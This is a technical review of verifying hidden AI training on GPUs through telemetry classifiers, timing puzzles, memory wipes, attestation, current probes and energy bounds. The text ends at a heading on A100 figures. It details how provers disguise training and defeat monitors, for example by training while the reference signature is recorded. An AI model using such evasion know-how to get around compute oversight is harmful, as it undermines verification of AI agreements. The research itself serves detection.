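Operators monitor their NVIDIA GPUs through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether its readings reveal training in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over PCIe, the link to the rest of the server.

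These readings contain no weights, prompts or training data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU. A detailed profiler would show more, but in one scheme Rahman and Tajdari cite, it makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

Average load is not enough to identify training, even though training takes more computation per token than inference and so should need more energy. On one type of H100, 101 of 286 non-training jobs had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies largely on how the readings change over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. It computes 166 statistics from each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, and 400 decision trees vote on whether the GPU was training.

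Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Three were consumer models (the RTX 4050 Laptop, 5080 and 5090) and six were data-centre models (two versions each of the A100 and H100, the H200 and the B200). Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. When they trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. A classifier trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs.

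### Five rounds of disguise and detection

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises that targeted the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the evader could also inspect the classifier's internals. To estimate how well the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, they left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the family they had left out.

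| Round and type of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on other families only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3. Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
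| 5. Using knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After training on a family, the classifier detected all of it in every round. A verifier using the classifier would therefore do well against known disguises but less well against new ones, especially if the prover had a copy of it.

The results for several GPUs are the most relevant to large training runs. Training makes GPUs exchange data in characteristic patterns, which give the classifier more to recognise. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with at most eight GPUs. They did not test chips from other makers or disguises that change the low-level GPU code.

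### What the accuracy figures average

The paper's best-known figure is 98.2% accuracy, which later work has described differently. The figures answer different questions:

| Figure | What it averages over |
|---|---|
| 98.2% | 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, from 1,396 runs on all nine GPU models |
| 95.2% | 18 families of disguise, each left out of training in turn and counted equally |
| 92.2% | The same 18 families plus the two from round 5 |
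| 87.4% | Eight variants of one round-5 family |
| 42.6% | Three variants of the other round-5 family |

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a baseline for undisguised work. But the 1,396 runs are nearly all of the 1,404 collected, so they must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. The test held out individual runs rather than whole families, so the classifier could have trained on other runs with the same disguise. The 98.2% is best read as the chance of correctly labelling half a minute of a familiar kind of work.

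*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the 98.2% as the average over twenty families that the classifier had not seen, but Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2% for that test. The "43–87%" in their abstract gives the averages for the two round-5 families, 43% for one and 87% for the other.

False alarms are also a problem at scale. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows in which no training was running. At that rate, it would flag about 120 of the chatbot company's 4,000 GPUs at any moment, even if the company were honest. Since a large training run lasts for weeks, a verifier could wait until the same GPUs had been flagged for hours. That would remove random errors, but it would not help with an honest job that always resembles training.

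The classifier also detects hidden work only if it differs in type from the declared work. If a company runs a second, undeclared model for inference beside its chatbot, "inference" is still the correct label. The same is true of "training" if the company declares one training run and secretly trains another model on the same GPU.

### Puzzles that compete with hidden work

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that trusts neither the server nor the GPU, and so ignores the chip's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer on its own clock. If another job is using the same part of the chip, the answer should arrive late.

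They tested three kinds of timing puzzle:

- **Hash search.** The GPU does proof of work, as in Bitcoin, but with a hash function that needs a lot of memory. This occupies the general-purpose cores and the memory.
- **Repeated squaring.** The GPU squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. Many chains run side by side on the general-purpose cores.
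- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU does a similar proof of work by multiplying large random matrices. This occupies the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, hash searches took longer when a language model was running on the same chip. A model using 9 GB of memory delayed them more than one using 2 GB. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzles more.

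Monfared and colleagues leave detection thresholds to future work, so they don't report a false-alarm rate, a rate of missed jobs or the share of capacity that could stay hidden. In a rough calculation based on their timing model for the hash search, hidden work that takes a share h of the capacity the puzzle needs multiplies the average search time by 1/(1 − h). But the search depends on luck, so its duration varies widely even on an otherwise idle chip.

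The suggested minimum is 20 timed puzzles. With 20 puzzles and a 5% false-alarm rate, hidden work must use about 42% of the tested capacity for the verifier to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting hidden work that uses 10% with the same reliability takes about 550 puzzles. Repeated squaring should need far fewer repetitions because it takes nearly the same time on every attempt, but it mainly detects work on the general-purpose cores.

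These numbers depend on the verifier knowing how long the puzzles would take if only declared work were running. That is easy to measure for a GPU declared idle. On a busy GPU, the chatbot also delays the puzzles, by an amount that changes with the number of users. The verifier would have to predict that delay, which is much like estimating how much capacity a declared job needs in compute accounting.

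The puzzles also test the chip only while they run, and the experiments did not include a prover that pauses its hidden job when a puzzle arrives. Sending puzzles continuously would close this gap, but in ten-minute tests it raised power use and noticeably slowed a legitimate language model.

### Testing whether memory is free

Monfared and colleagues' fourth test uses little computation. The verifier has the GPU store a large block of random data. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash of that number combined with data from across the block. If the prover has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory to make room for another job, the data has to come back over the slower PCIe link.

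With a 60 GB block on an H100, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, so they were easy to tell apart. When the H100 also ran a 72-billion-parameter model, part of the block no longer fit on the GPU and the answers were visibly slower.

This test limits how much memory a hidden job can use on each chip, but not how much computing it does. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the test leaves about 20 GB for other work, enough for the 16-bit weights of a model with almost 10 billion parameters. Such a model could use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity between tests.

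A declared job cannot use the 60 GB either, so the test suits GPUs that the prover has declared idle, such as spares that must stay switched on. The prover might also have a different GPU answer the test. Monfared and colleagues propose mixing the chip's characteristic rounding errors into the calculation, which would reveal a substitute of a different model but not one of the same model. In a cluster of identical GPUs, the verifier would therefore have to test them all at once.

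### Wiping all the memory

Memory wiping extends this test to everything a machine can store. A training run has to keep its weights for weeks as it updates them. If the prover must periodically overwrite all its memory, a hidden run loses its progress unless the prover has copied the weights elsewhere, which network taps are meant to detect. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes wiping as an extra defence for a system based on recomputing random samples.

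Memory-erasure protocols come from work on securing small connected devices. A verifier tells a device to erase its memory, including any malware, and prove that it has done so. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first experimental comparison of these protocols and finds that they can take several seconds on slow devices, which have far less memory than AI servers.

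samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering company Amodo Design, describes experiments on servers with H200 GPUs. The simplest method is to send the prover enough random numbers to fill its memory and then ask for some of them back. For a whole rack, with about 500 TB to fill, sending the numbers over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. samdorey instead has the machine generate the filling from a short seed. Each location n receives a value that depends on the values at other locations, p₁ to pₖ:

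L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

As before, H is a hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The server's processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, so the scheme fills ordinary memory only with values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. A prover that has discarded a value to make room for something else cannot rebuild it before the deadline. By the same formula for spot checks, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of exposing a prover that kept back 1% of its memory.

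Most of the computation goes into intermediate values that the machine does not keep. Filling 130 GiB of memory in one piece would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small pieces makes this much faster, and samdorey estimates 43 minutes for a GB200 tray (a server with four of NVIDIA's newer GPUs), not counting its disks. A 1 TB test drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged 160 MiB per second over a full write. At such speeds, filling the 15 TB of disk in a tray could take more than 24 hours.

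At 43 minutes per wipe, verifiers could not erase memory every few minutes, which one of the proposals for slowing training would require. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of a cluster's time. In the day between wipes, 4,000 GPUs at 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second could do about 1.4×10²³ operations, less than half the number used to train GPT-3. That would be the limit for a hidden run on the whole cluster if the prover could not save anything across a wipe.

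Some memory can't be wiped, because it holds the program that does the wiping. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB in total, apparently per tray. In that case, 1,000 trays could retain about 1 TB, which is more than the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier would therefore also need to check what the unwiped memory contains. The wipe must also cover every machine at the same time, or the prover could move data from one to the next. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey hasn't worked out how to wipe it yet.

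### Readings that pass through the prover's hands

NVML's power readings seem to be accurate for ordinary jobs. When Rahman and Tajdari compared them with a smart plug's readings on a desktop computer, each extra watt in NVML's readings corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. But NVML's readings reach the verifier through software that the prover may control.

How serious this is depends on who the prover is. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company controls only its own programs, so the cloud company can read NVML itself. But a company or government that owns the machines controls all the software on them, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could invent the readings, or replay those of an approved job while a hidden one runs. A better classifier would not help, so they measure the chip's current from outside instead.

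Timing puzzles and memory wipes are harder to forge because the verifier times the responses and can check the answers. But the prover's software passes the puzzle to the GPU and can choose which chip works on it and what else runs at the same time.

Attestation is meant to make a chip's reports trustworthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic steps. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to sign its measurements, including a record of the firmware it has loaded. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. If the verifier includes a fresh random number in each request, the prover cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

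Rahman and Tajdari say that, besides this signed channel, their classifier would need secure boot and a path from the sensors to the monitoring program that the prover cannot alter. Secure boot lets a machine start only authorised software, so the prover could not swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

A signed report can still contain false numbers, because the signature only shows where the report came from. Today's GPUs count arithmetic operations and memory accesses, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset these counters.

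Confidential computing goes further by running a program in a protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and attesting to which program is running. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that on NVIDIA's GPUs this works only together with similar protection in the server's main processor. Monfared and colleagues cite several successful attacks on the Intel and AMD versions of that processor protection, and say that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what its system is designed to withstand. A government that owns the data centre could attempt such physical attacks.

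Attested records can also be incomplete. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that a trusted execution environment makes it harder to falsify the record of a job, but does not stop the developer from running other software that makes no record. Baker and colleagues raise the related concern that a prover could delete or hide certificates for declared jobs.

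A counter that can only go up would address this. The chip would count every operation it ever performs and sign the number each declared job used. If the total rises by more than the declared jobs account for, something else has run. The verifier would still need to know that each declared job did not contain other work.

### What still has to be built

O'Gara and colleagues say that such a counter would need secure meters that count operations and data transfers, with totals that users cannot reset and that survive a loss of power. Permanent memory is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. They therefore suggest saving the count perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save it once more if the power fails. The readings would also need protection on their way from the meter to the part of the chip that signs them.

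Physical protection may be harder. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other small chips, whereas AI chips use hundreds of watts, and any sealed enclosure has to let that heat out. The enclosure must also rarely raise false alarms, since even a small rate per chip would disrupt a cluster of thousands. A trustworthy report from one chip gives little information about a training run spread over thousands, so researchers still have to work out how to combine reports. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's technologies as a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

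The flexHEG design avoids some of these difficulties by using a separate secure processor. Petrie and Aarne want this "guarantee processor" to be simple enough for outsiders to audit, with a published design that inspectors can compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. In their preferred version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the processor, so the verifier does not need to trust the AI chip's reports. They suggest building the processor into the network card, which another manufacturer could supply. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the processor could combine detailed receipts from the hardware into a general statement about a job, so that the details never leave the device. This works only for rules precise enough for a machine to check.

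Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering if it is used for verification alone. An agreement that also restricts what chips can do in future would need an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody breaks in. Their rough guess is that companies would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances and 5% if regulation required it.

Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, because much of the hardware for later AI development may already be in place by 2030. Building the processor into new AI chips would take too long to meet the 2027 target. They estimate that such chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without it in leading AI development, so if a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, but a prover might find it easier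 to separate them from the chip. Until better hardware exists, Petrie and Aarne see a role for software in trusted execution environments, backed by tamper-evident seals, intelligence agencies and additional sensors.

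## Measuring a GPU's supply current from outside

A prover that controls a server's software can falsify the power readings the server reports. It has much less control over the current in the GPU's power cable, because changing that current means changing what the GPU does. In two 2026 studies, researchers measured the current with a separate probe and tried to infer the GPU's work from it. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the current shows that a GPU is training a model. In November, Kimpson tested whether it shows that the GPU is doing anything other than its declared work, which is closer to what completeness requires.

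### The probe

Both studies used an NVIDIA H200 and a Rogowski coil, a loop that closes around a cable without cutting into it. A changing current in the cable induces a voltage in the loop, and an oscilloscope records the voltage. The coil responds to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second. It doesn't register steady current, so it can't measure how much energy the GPU uses. Slower patterns, such as the cycle of training steps, still appear as changes in the strength of the faster fluctuations.

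Gargiulo and Kulp took about ten million samples a second and Kimpson took 200,000, whereas Rahman and Tajdari read the chip's own telemetry once a second. In both probe studies, the prover may run any software on the GPU but cannot touch the probe. To keep the probe out of the prover's reach in a real data centre, a verifier would need tamper-resistant equipment and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, continuous monitoring on site.

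A fast probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A slower probe might leak less, and it would still work. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, their method's accuracy fell from 97% to 95%.

### Recognising training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each update. They also recorded an idle GPU and 24 tasks unrelated to AI models, such as sorting. They recorded each workload ten times for five seconds, producing 930 traces.

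Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each trace to 30 numbers that describe how the signal divides among frequency bands and how regularly it repeats. None depends on the signal's overall strength. A classifier built from decision trees then uses these numbers to label the GPU's work as training, inference or other work. When trained on some model families and tested on others, it was correct 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

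Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser step, which inference lacks. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy. The optimiser step then reads the weights and gradients from memory and writes new weights back, with little arithmetic, so the current becomes quieter and its mix of frequencies changes.

The 97% comes from favourable conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted the batches so that every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. When Llama 3.1 405B was trained, updates came 6.2 seconds apart, so about a fifth of five-second recordings would have fallen entirely between two updates. A verifier that records continuously can avoid this by using longer windows. The inference traces also contained only prefill-style passes, although a chatbot's GPUs spend much of their time decoding.

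### What disguises cost and how often they work

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods on all 17 models. The table gives the share the classifier recognised as training. The ranges are 95% intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from testing only 17 model families.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on honest work only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four disguises, tested on new models |
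|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

LoRA with inference was the hardest to detect because the optimiser step took up only about 1% of each recording, and the 30 numbers describe the recording as a whole. The added rule looks for the step itself, using the depth of the deepest dip in the signal:

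depth = 1 − (lowest average over 20 milliseconds) / (median level).

A steady signal has a depth near 0. The typical depth in this disguise was 0.68, well above the rule's threshold, which ranges from 0.32 to 0.47 depending on the classifier. An idle GPU also produces a dip, so the rule requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10 kHz, as it does in an optimiser step.

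The rule raised detection to at least 98% for a classifier that had no examples of this disguise. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with the disguise in mind, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would handle a new one. On recordings they had not used to set the threshold, the rule also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. With five-second windows, an increase of 2.5 points would mean 18 more false alarms per GPU each hour.

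Disguising training slows it down even when the disguise succeeds. The four methods cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In the compute-accounting example, a prover had room for about 8×10²³ hidden operations in a fortnight. With these losses, those operations would achieve only as much as 2.5 to 5.7×10²³ operations of normal training. In the hardest case, the prover is also limited to adjusting LoRA's small add-on rather than the whole model.

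### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier has to work on the prover's models, software and chips, which may differ from those the verifier used to train it. Scher and Thiergart also worry that a state could disguise training as inference by slowing it down. If training normally uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, slowing training to match inference would double its duration, a delay that a determined government might accept.

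They propose recording signatures of permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, watch the operator run its usual approved jobs, and record measurements such as power draw. After that, they would need only new measurements, unless these stopped matching the recorded ones. A prover would have to make hidden work look like a particular declared job, not just unlike training. The inspectors could record the signature with harmless prompts, because a model should produce similar measurements whether it answers questions about sport or national security.

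Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried this with signals measured outside the chip. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The hidden work was training disguised in five ways, including time-sharing (alternating with inference) and co-location (staying in memory alongside inference).

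Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers similar to the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used. The check then has three parts.

**The isolation forest.** This algorithm measures how unusual a window is by how easily random cuts separate it from recordings of declared work. To build a tree, it takes a sample of those recordings, picks one of the 25 numbers at random, and splits the sample at a random value. It keeps splitting until most windows are alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. To score a new window, the verifier follows it through 500 trees and averages the number of splits needed to isolate it, h:

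score = 2^(−h/c).

Here c is the average number of splits for a sample of that size, about 10 for the standard 256 windows. A window that takes an average number of splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer scores closer to 1. Kimpson built the forest from 57 minutes of declared work, with no examples of training.

Kimpson scored windows from another 28 minutes of declared decode and idle time and set the threshold at 0.629, the 95th percentile of their scores. The monitor therefore flags windows that take fewer than about seven splits to isolate. The reference consists of the recordings used to build the forest and those used to set the threshold.

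**The alarm.** The monitor scores a new window every second and flags it if the score is above the threshold. It raises an alarm when three of the last five windows are flagged, and ends the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row. The windows overlap, so a single odd second of current can affect about five of them. This rule therefore removes fewer chance alarms than it would with separate windows.

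### Results on the test day

The monitor flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises. Kimpson then ran the monitor continuously over about 13 hours of recordings from a single day. Some of the recordings had bursts of time-shared training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, hidden in declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that were recorded from start to finish. Excluding the 47 bursts that began when an alarm was already on, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about as short as the alarm rule allows.

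The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. It raised none during decode, but decode lasted only 0.475 hours (28.5 minutes), so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. At that upper rate, the chatbot company's 4,000 GPUs would produce about 25,000 false alarms an hour. Even at the idle rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours, they would produce about 480 an hour if all were idle. A large training run should cause alarms on hundreds of GPUs together, so a verifier could look for that pattern, but Kimpson used a single GPU and could not test this.

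Kimpson also trained a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on recordings from the same GPU, including examples of training, so it had the advantage of data on both the chip and the declared work. It caught the same 188 bursts but raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of decode.

Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings did worse on Kimpson's data. One trained only on honest work completely missed the hardest co-location run, in which training and inference had roughly equal shares of the chip and neither paused. Another, trained on disguised work as well, caught that run but labelled all the declared prefill as training, possibly because the disguised recordings contain so much prefill-like inference. Differences in measurement could also have contributed, since Kimpson's version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

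### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson tested how the signature check performs when its reference is wrong. The table compares the complete reference with two that omit some declared work.

| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Co-located training flagged | The 188 hidden bursts | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | All caught | One, during idle time |
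| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | 164 began during an alarm | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | All missed | None |

If the reference contains only decode, the monitor flags an idle GPU as suspicious. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the constant alarms alert the verifier that something is wrong. This failure could happen without cheating if inspectors forgot to record idle time.

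Adding idle time only to the threshold recordings stops the alarms but makes the monitor miss all the hidden training. A forest built from decode scores an idle GPU as even more anomalous than a training run, so a threshold high enough to accept idle time also accepts training. This monitor raises no alarms on honest work, whereas the working monitor raised one, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that a monitor works.

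A prover could also cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson found that adding a minute and a half of ordinary training to the 28 minutes of threshold recordings made the monitor miss the hardest co-location run entirely. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded scores, so once training makes up 5% of the recordings, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces.

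If the recordings used to build the forest include training, the forest treats training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of these recordings, about four minutes' worth, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all LoRA training. It could still partly detect the hardest co-location run until training made up about 60% of the recordings.

### Positive controls and witnessed recordings

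A verifier can expose some silent failures with a positive control, a sample of work that it knows is training and that the monitor should flag. The verifier can use stored recordings, so the prover's GPU doesn't have to run anything new. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17%.

Testing the monitor on ordinary training doesn't reveal every fault, because ordinary training is too easy to detect. After Kimpson added the minute and a half of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but caught none of the hardest co-location run. The control therefore has to look as much like declared work as the best-disguised hidden work would. Verifiers need examples of disguised training to test the signature check, although they can build it without them.

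A positive control also can't establish what ran while the verifier made the reference. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they try to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) reviews two kinds of system for doing this. An attribute system checks for properties that a warhead should have, and a template system compares the object with a known warhead. A template works only if the item used to make it is authentic, and Kimpson notes that the reference for a signature check has the same weakness.

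Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings under conditions where the prover cannot train. Kimpson's reference came from honest runs, so the experiments did not test how to arrange this. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that is running. Replaying the declared answers afterwards would not reveal a hidden job that ran between them. At least while recording, inspectors would need to control the server's software or rule out a second program in some other way.

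Baker and colleagues suggest recording the signatures on the verifier's own hardware instead. The prover could not tamper with those recordings, but the prover's chips would have to produce similar enough signatures. Kimpson did not test whether signatures transfer between chips, and even recordings from a single chip varied from day to day. References made from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The complete reference, which combined several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each at the very start of a run. A verifier would therefore have to arrange several witnessed sessions and repeat them whenever the prover introduced a job with a new signature.

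### Two different tests of completeness

The classifier and the signature check would both flag an obvious training run on a GPU declared to be serving a chatbot. They differ more on other kinds of undeclared work.

| What the GPU does | "Is this training?" | "Is this the declared work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work unrelated to AI | No alarm in Kimpson's test | In alarm 99.8% of the time |
| Undeclared inference with another model | Correctly labelled inference, so no alarm | May raise an alarm; untested |
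| A second training run beside a declared one | Correctly labelled training, so no alarm | May raise an alarm; untested |
| A new, honest job that nobody has recorded | May raise an alarm if it resembles training | Raises an alarm if its signature is new |

A classifier is the right test for an agreement that only forbids training on certain chips, and its result also shows inspectors what kind of violation to look for. An alarm from the signature check shows only that the current does not match the declaration. Training, disguised training and work unrelated to AI all received similar scores, as did a training program that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation.

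Completeness covers all undeclared work, so the signature check suits it better in principle. It may still miss hidden work that resembles the declared job. The 25 numbers don't reflect the overall strength of the signal, so extra requests to the same chatbot might look like ordinary traffic. In the experiment that added some full fine-tuning to the forest, the monitor accepted a separate run of the same kind. On a cluster that declares training, it might also accept an undeclared model trained in the same way as the declared one.

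Signatures could also help with compute accounting. In one version proposed by Baker and colleagues, the verifier credits a chip-hour to a declared job only if the physical signature matches what that job should produce. This might catch a prover secretly using faster code than the verifier thought possible, because faster code could change the signature. Secretly running a chatbot at lower precision might also change the signature, but neither study tested substituted work of this kind.

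### From one GPU to a cluster

Both studies used one GPU at a time, while a large training run uses thousands. Communication among many GPUs may make training easier to recognise, as Rahman and Tajdari found with on-chip telemetry on servers with up to eight GPUs. But a real provider might serve dozens of models under constantly changing load. The verifier would have to record all of that work, and each added recording could make the monitor accept more kinds of hidden work. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow. The 168-million-parameter model is also much smaller than the models that companies serve.

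The biggest untested risk is a prover that adapts to the monitor. Kimpson's disguises were not designed to defeat this check, and they did not include the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. The forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues that verifiers should assume the prover knows the detector, since both sides of an agreement would need to inspect it. Even without such a prover, the margin is thin. The lowest score in the hardest co-location run was 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629 that rose as high as 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it.

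Neither study determined how much hidden work could go undetected. In Kimpson's co-location tests, training had a target share of at least a quarter of the chip. If a prover secretly used 10% of each of 4,000 GPUs for training, it would have the equivalent of 400 GPUs, and these experiments do not show whether the monitor would detect it.

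## How much hidden computation an energy meter leaves possible

Every operation a chip performs uses some energy, so an energy meter might put a limit on the amount of hidden work. The studies of supply current did not provide such a limit. If a verifier knew how much energy a GPU used in a day and how much each operation needed, dividing the first by the second would give the number of operations. Subtracting the declared operations would then give the number of hidden ones, whatever kind of work they were part of.

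Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection and notes that verifiers of an international agreement could convert energy use into an approximate number of operations. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how inaccurate that estimate could be when the prover is trying to cheat. On NVIDIA's A100, if a power meter were the only check, a prover could hide more operations than the GPU can perform at full capacity in the number format of its declared work.

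### One reading, many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a GPU's power draw:

P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. The energy per operation, r, is usually around a picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. P₀ is the overhead, the power the GPU draws for anything other than computing, such as current that leaks through its transistors.

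Suppose the meter reads 250 W and the overhead is 50 W. The other 200 W could come from 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or from 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. The verifier can't tell which happened without knowing the energy per operation.

The prover has a lot of influence over r, the energy used per operation. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so r depends on how much switching an operation causes and on the supply voltage. Numbers with more bits need more circuitry, and fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than reusing data already on the chip. A faster clock doesn't change r by itself, but GPUs normally raise the voltage along with the clock speed, and r grows with the square of the voltage.

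A GPU's power draw also depends on the values it multiplies. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and the power varied by up to 67%. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that a Hopper GPU, one generation newer than the A100, stayed below 200 W when multiplying zeros but quickly reached its 350 W limit with random numbers.

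A verifier can't rely on timing to detect when a change in the values being processed has changed a chip's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which the choice of values changed power by nearly 40%. In that study's main A100 experiments, the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond.

### Deriving the limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a perfect meter that the prover cannot tamper with. They also assume the verifier knows that the declared work ran, how many operations it took and which number format it used. The prover controls everything else, including the values, the clock and the GPU's idle states.

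Let M be the GPU's peak rate in the declared format and h the declared utilisation, so that declared work averages hM operations a second. The verifier knows only that each declared operation needs between r₁ and r₂, that each hidden one needs at least q, and that the overhead lies within a band ΔP₀ wide. The limit on energy then follows in four steps:

1. An honest GPU could draw as much as r₂hM plus the highest overhead. The verifier has no grounds for an alarm below that total.
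2. The declared work might really have needed only r₁hM plus the lowest overhead.
3. The difference, (r₂ − r₁)hM + ΔP₀, is power that hidden work could use unnoticed.
4. Dividing by q gives the largest number of hidden operations per second. Dividing by M expresses it as a share of the GPU's capacity.

The result is

hidden share ≤ s·h + b, with s = (r₂ − r₁)/q and b = ΔP₀/(qM).

The slope s reflects uncertainty about the declared work, so the prover can hide more computation when it declares more work. The constant b reflects uncertainty about the overhead, which remains even if the prover declares no work.

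Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If hidden work uses a format whose peak rate is γ times that of the declared format, the free time is enough for (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

hidden share ≤ min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ].

The energy limit rises with h and the time limit falls, so the bound is highest where they cross, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ). The prover chooses how much work to declare, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to assume this worst case.

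The time limit is stricter than a capacity ledger in one respect. It assumes that declared work ran at the chip's published peak rate, so a prover can't gain hidden capacity by writing faster code than the verifier thought possible.

### The figures for an A100

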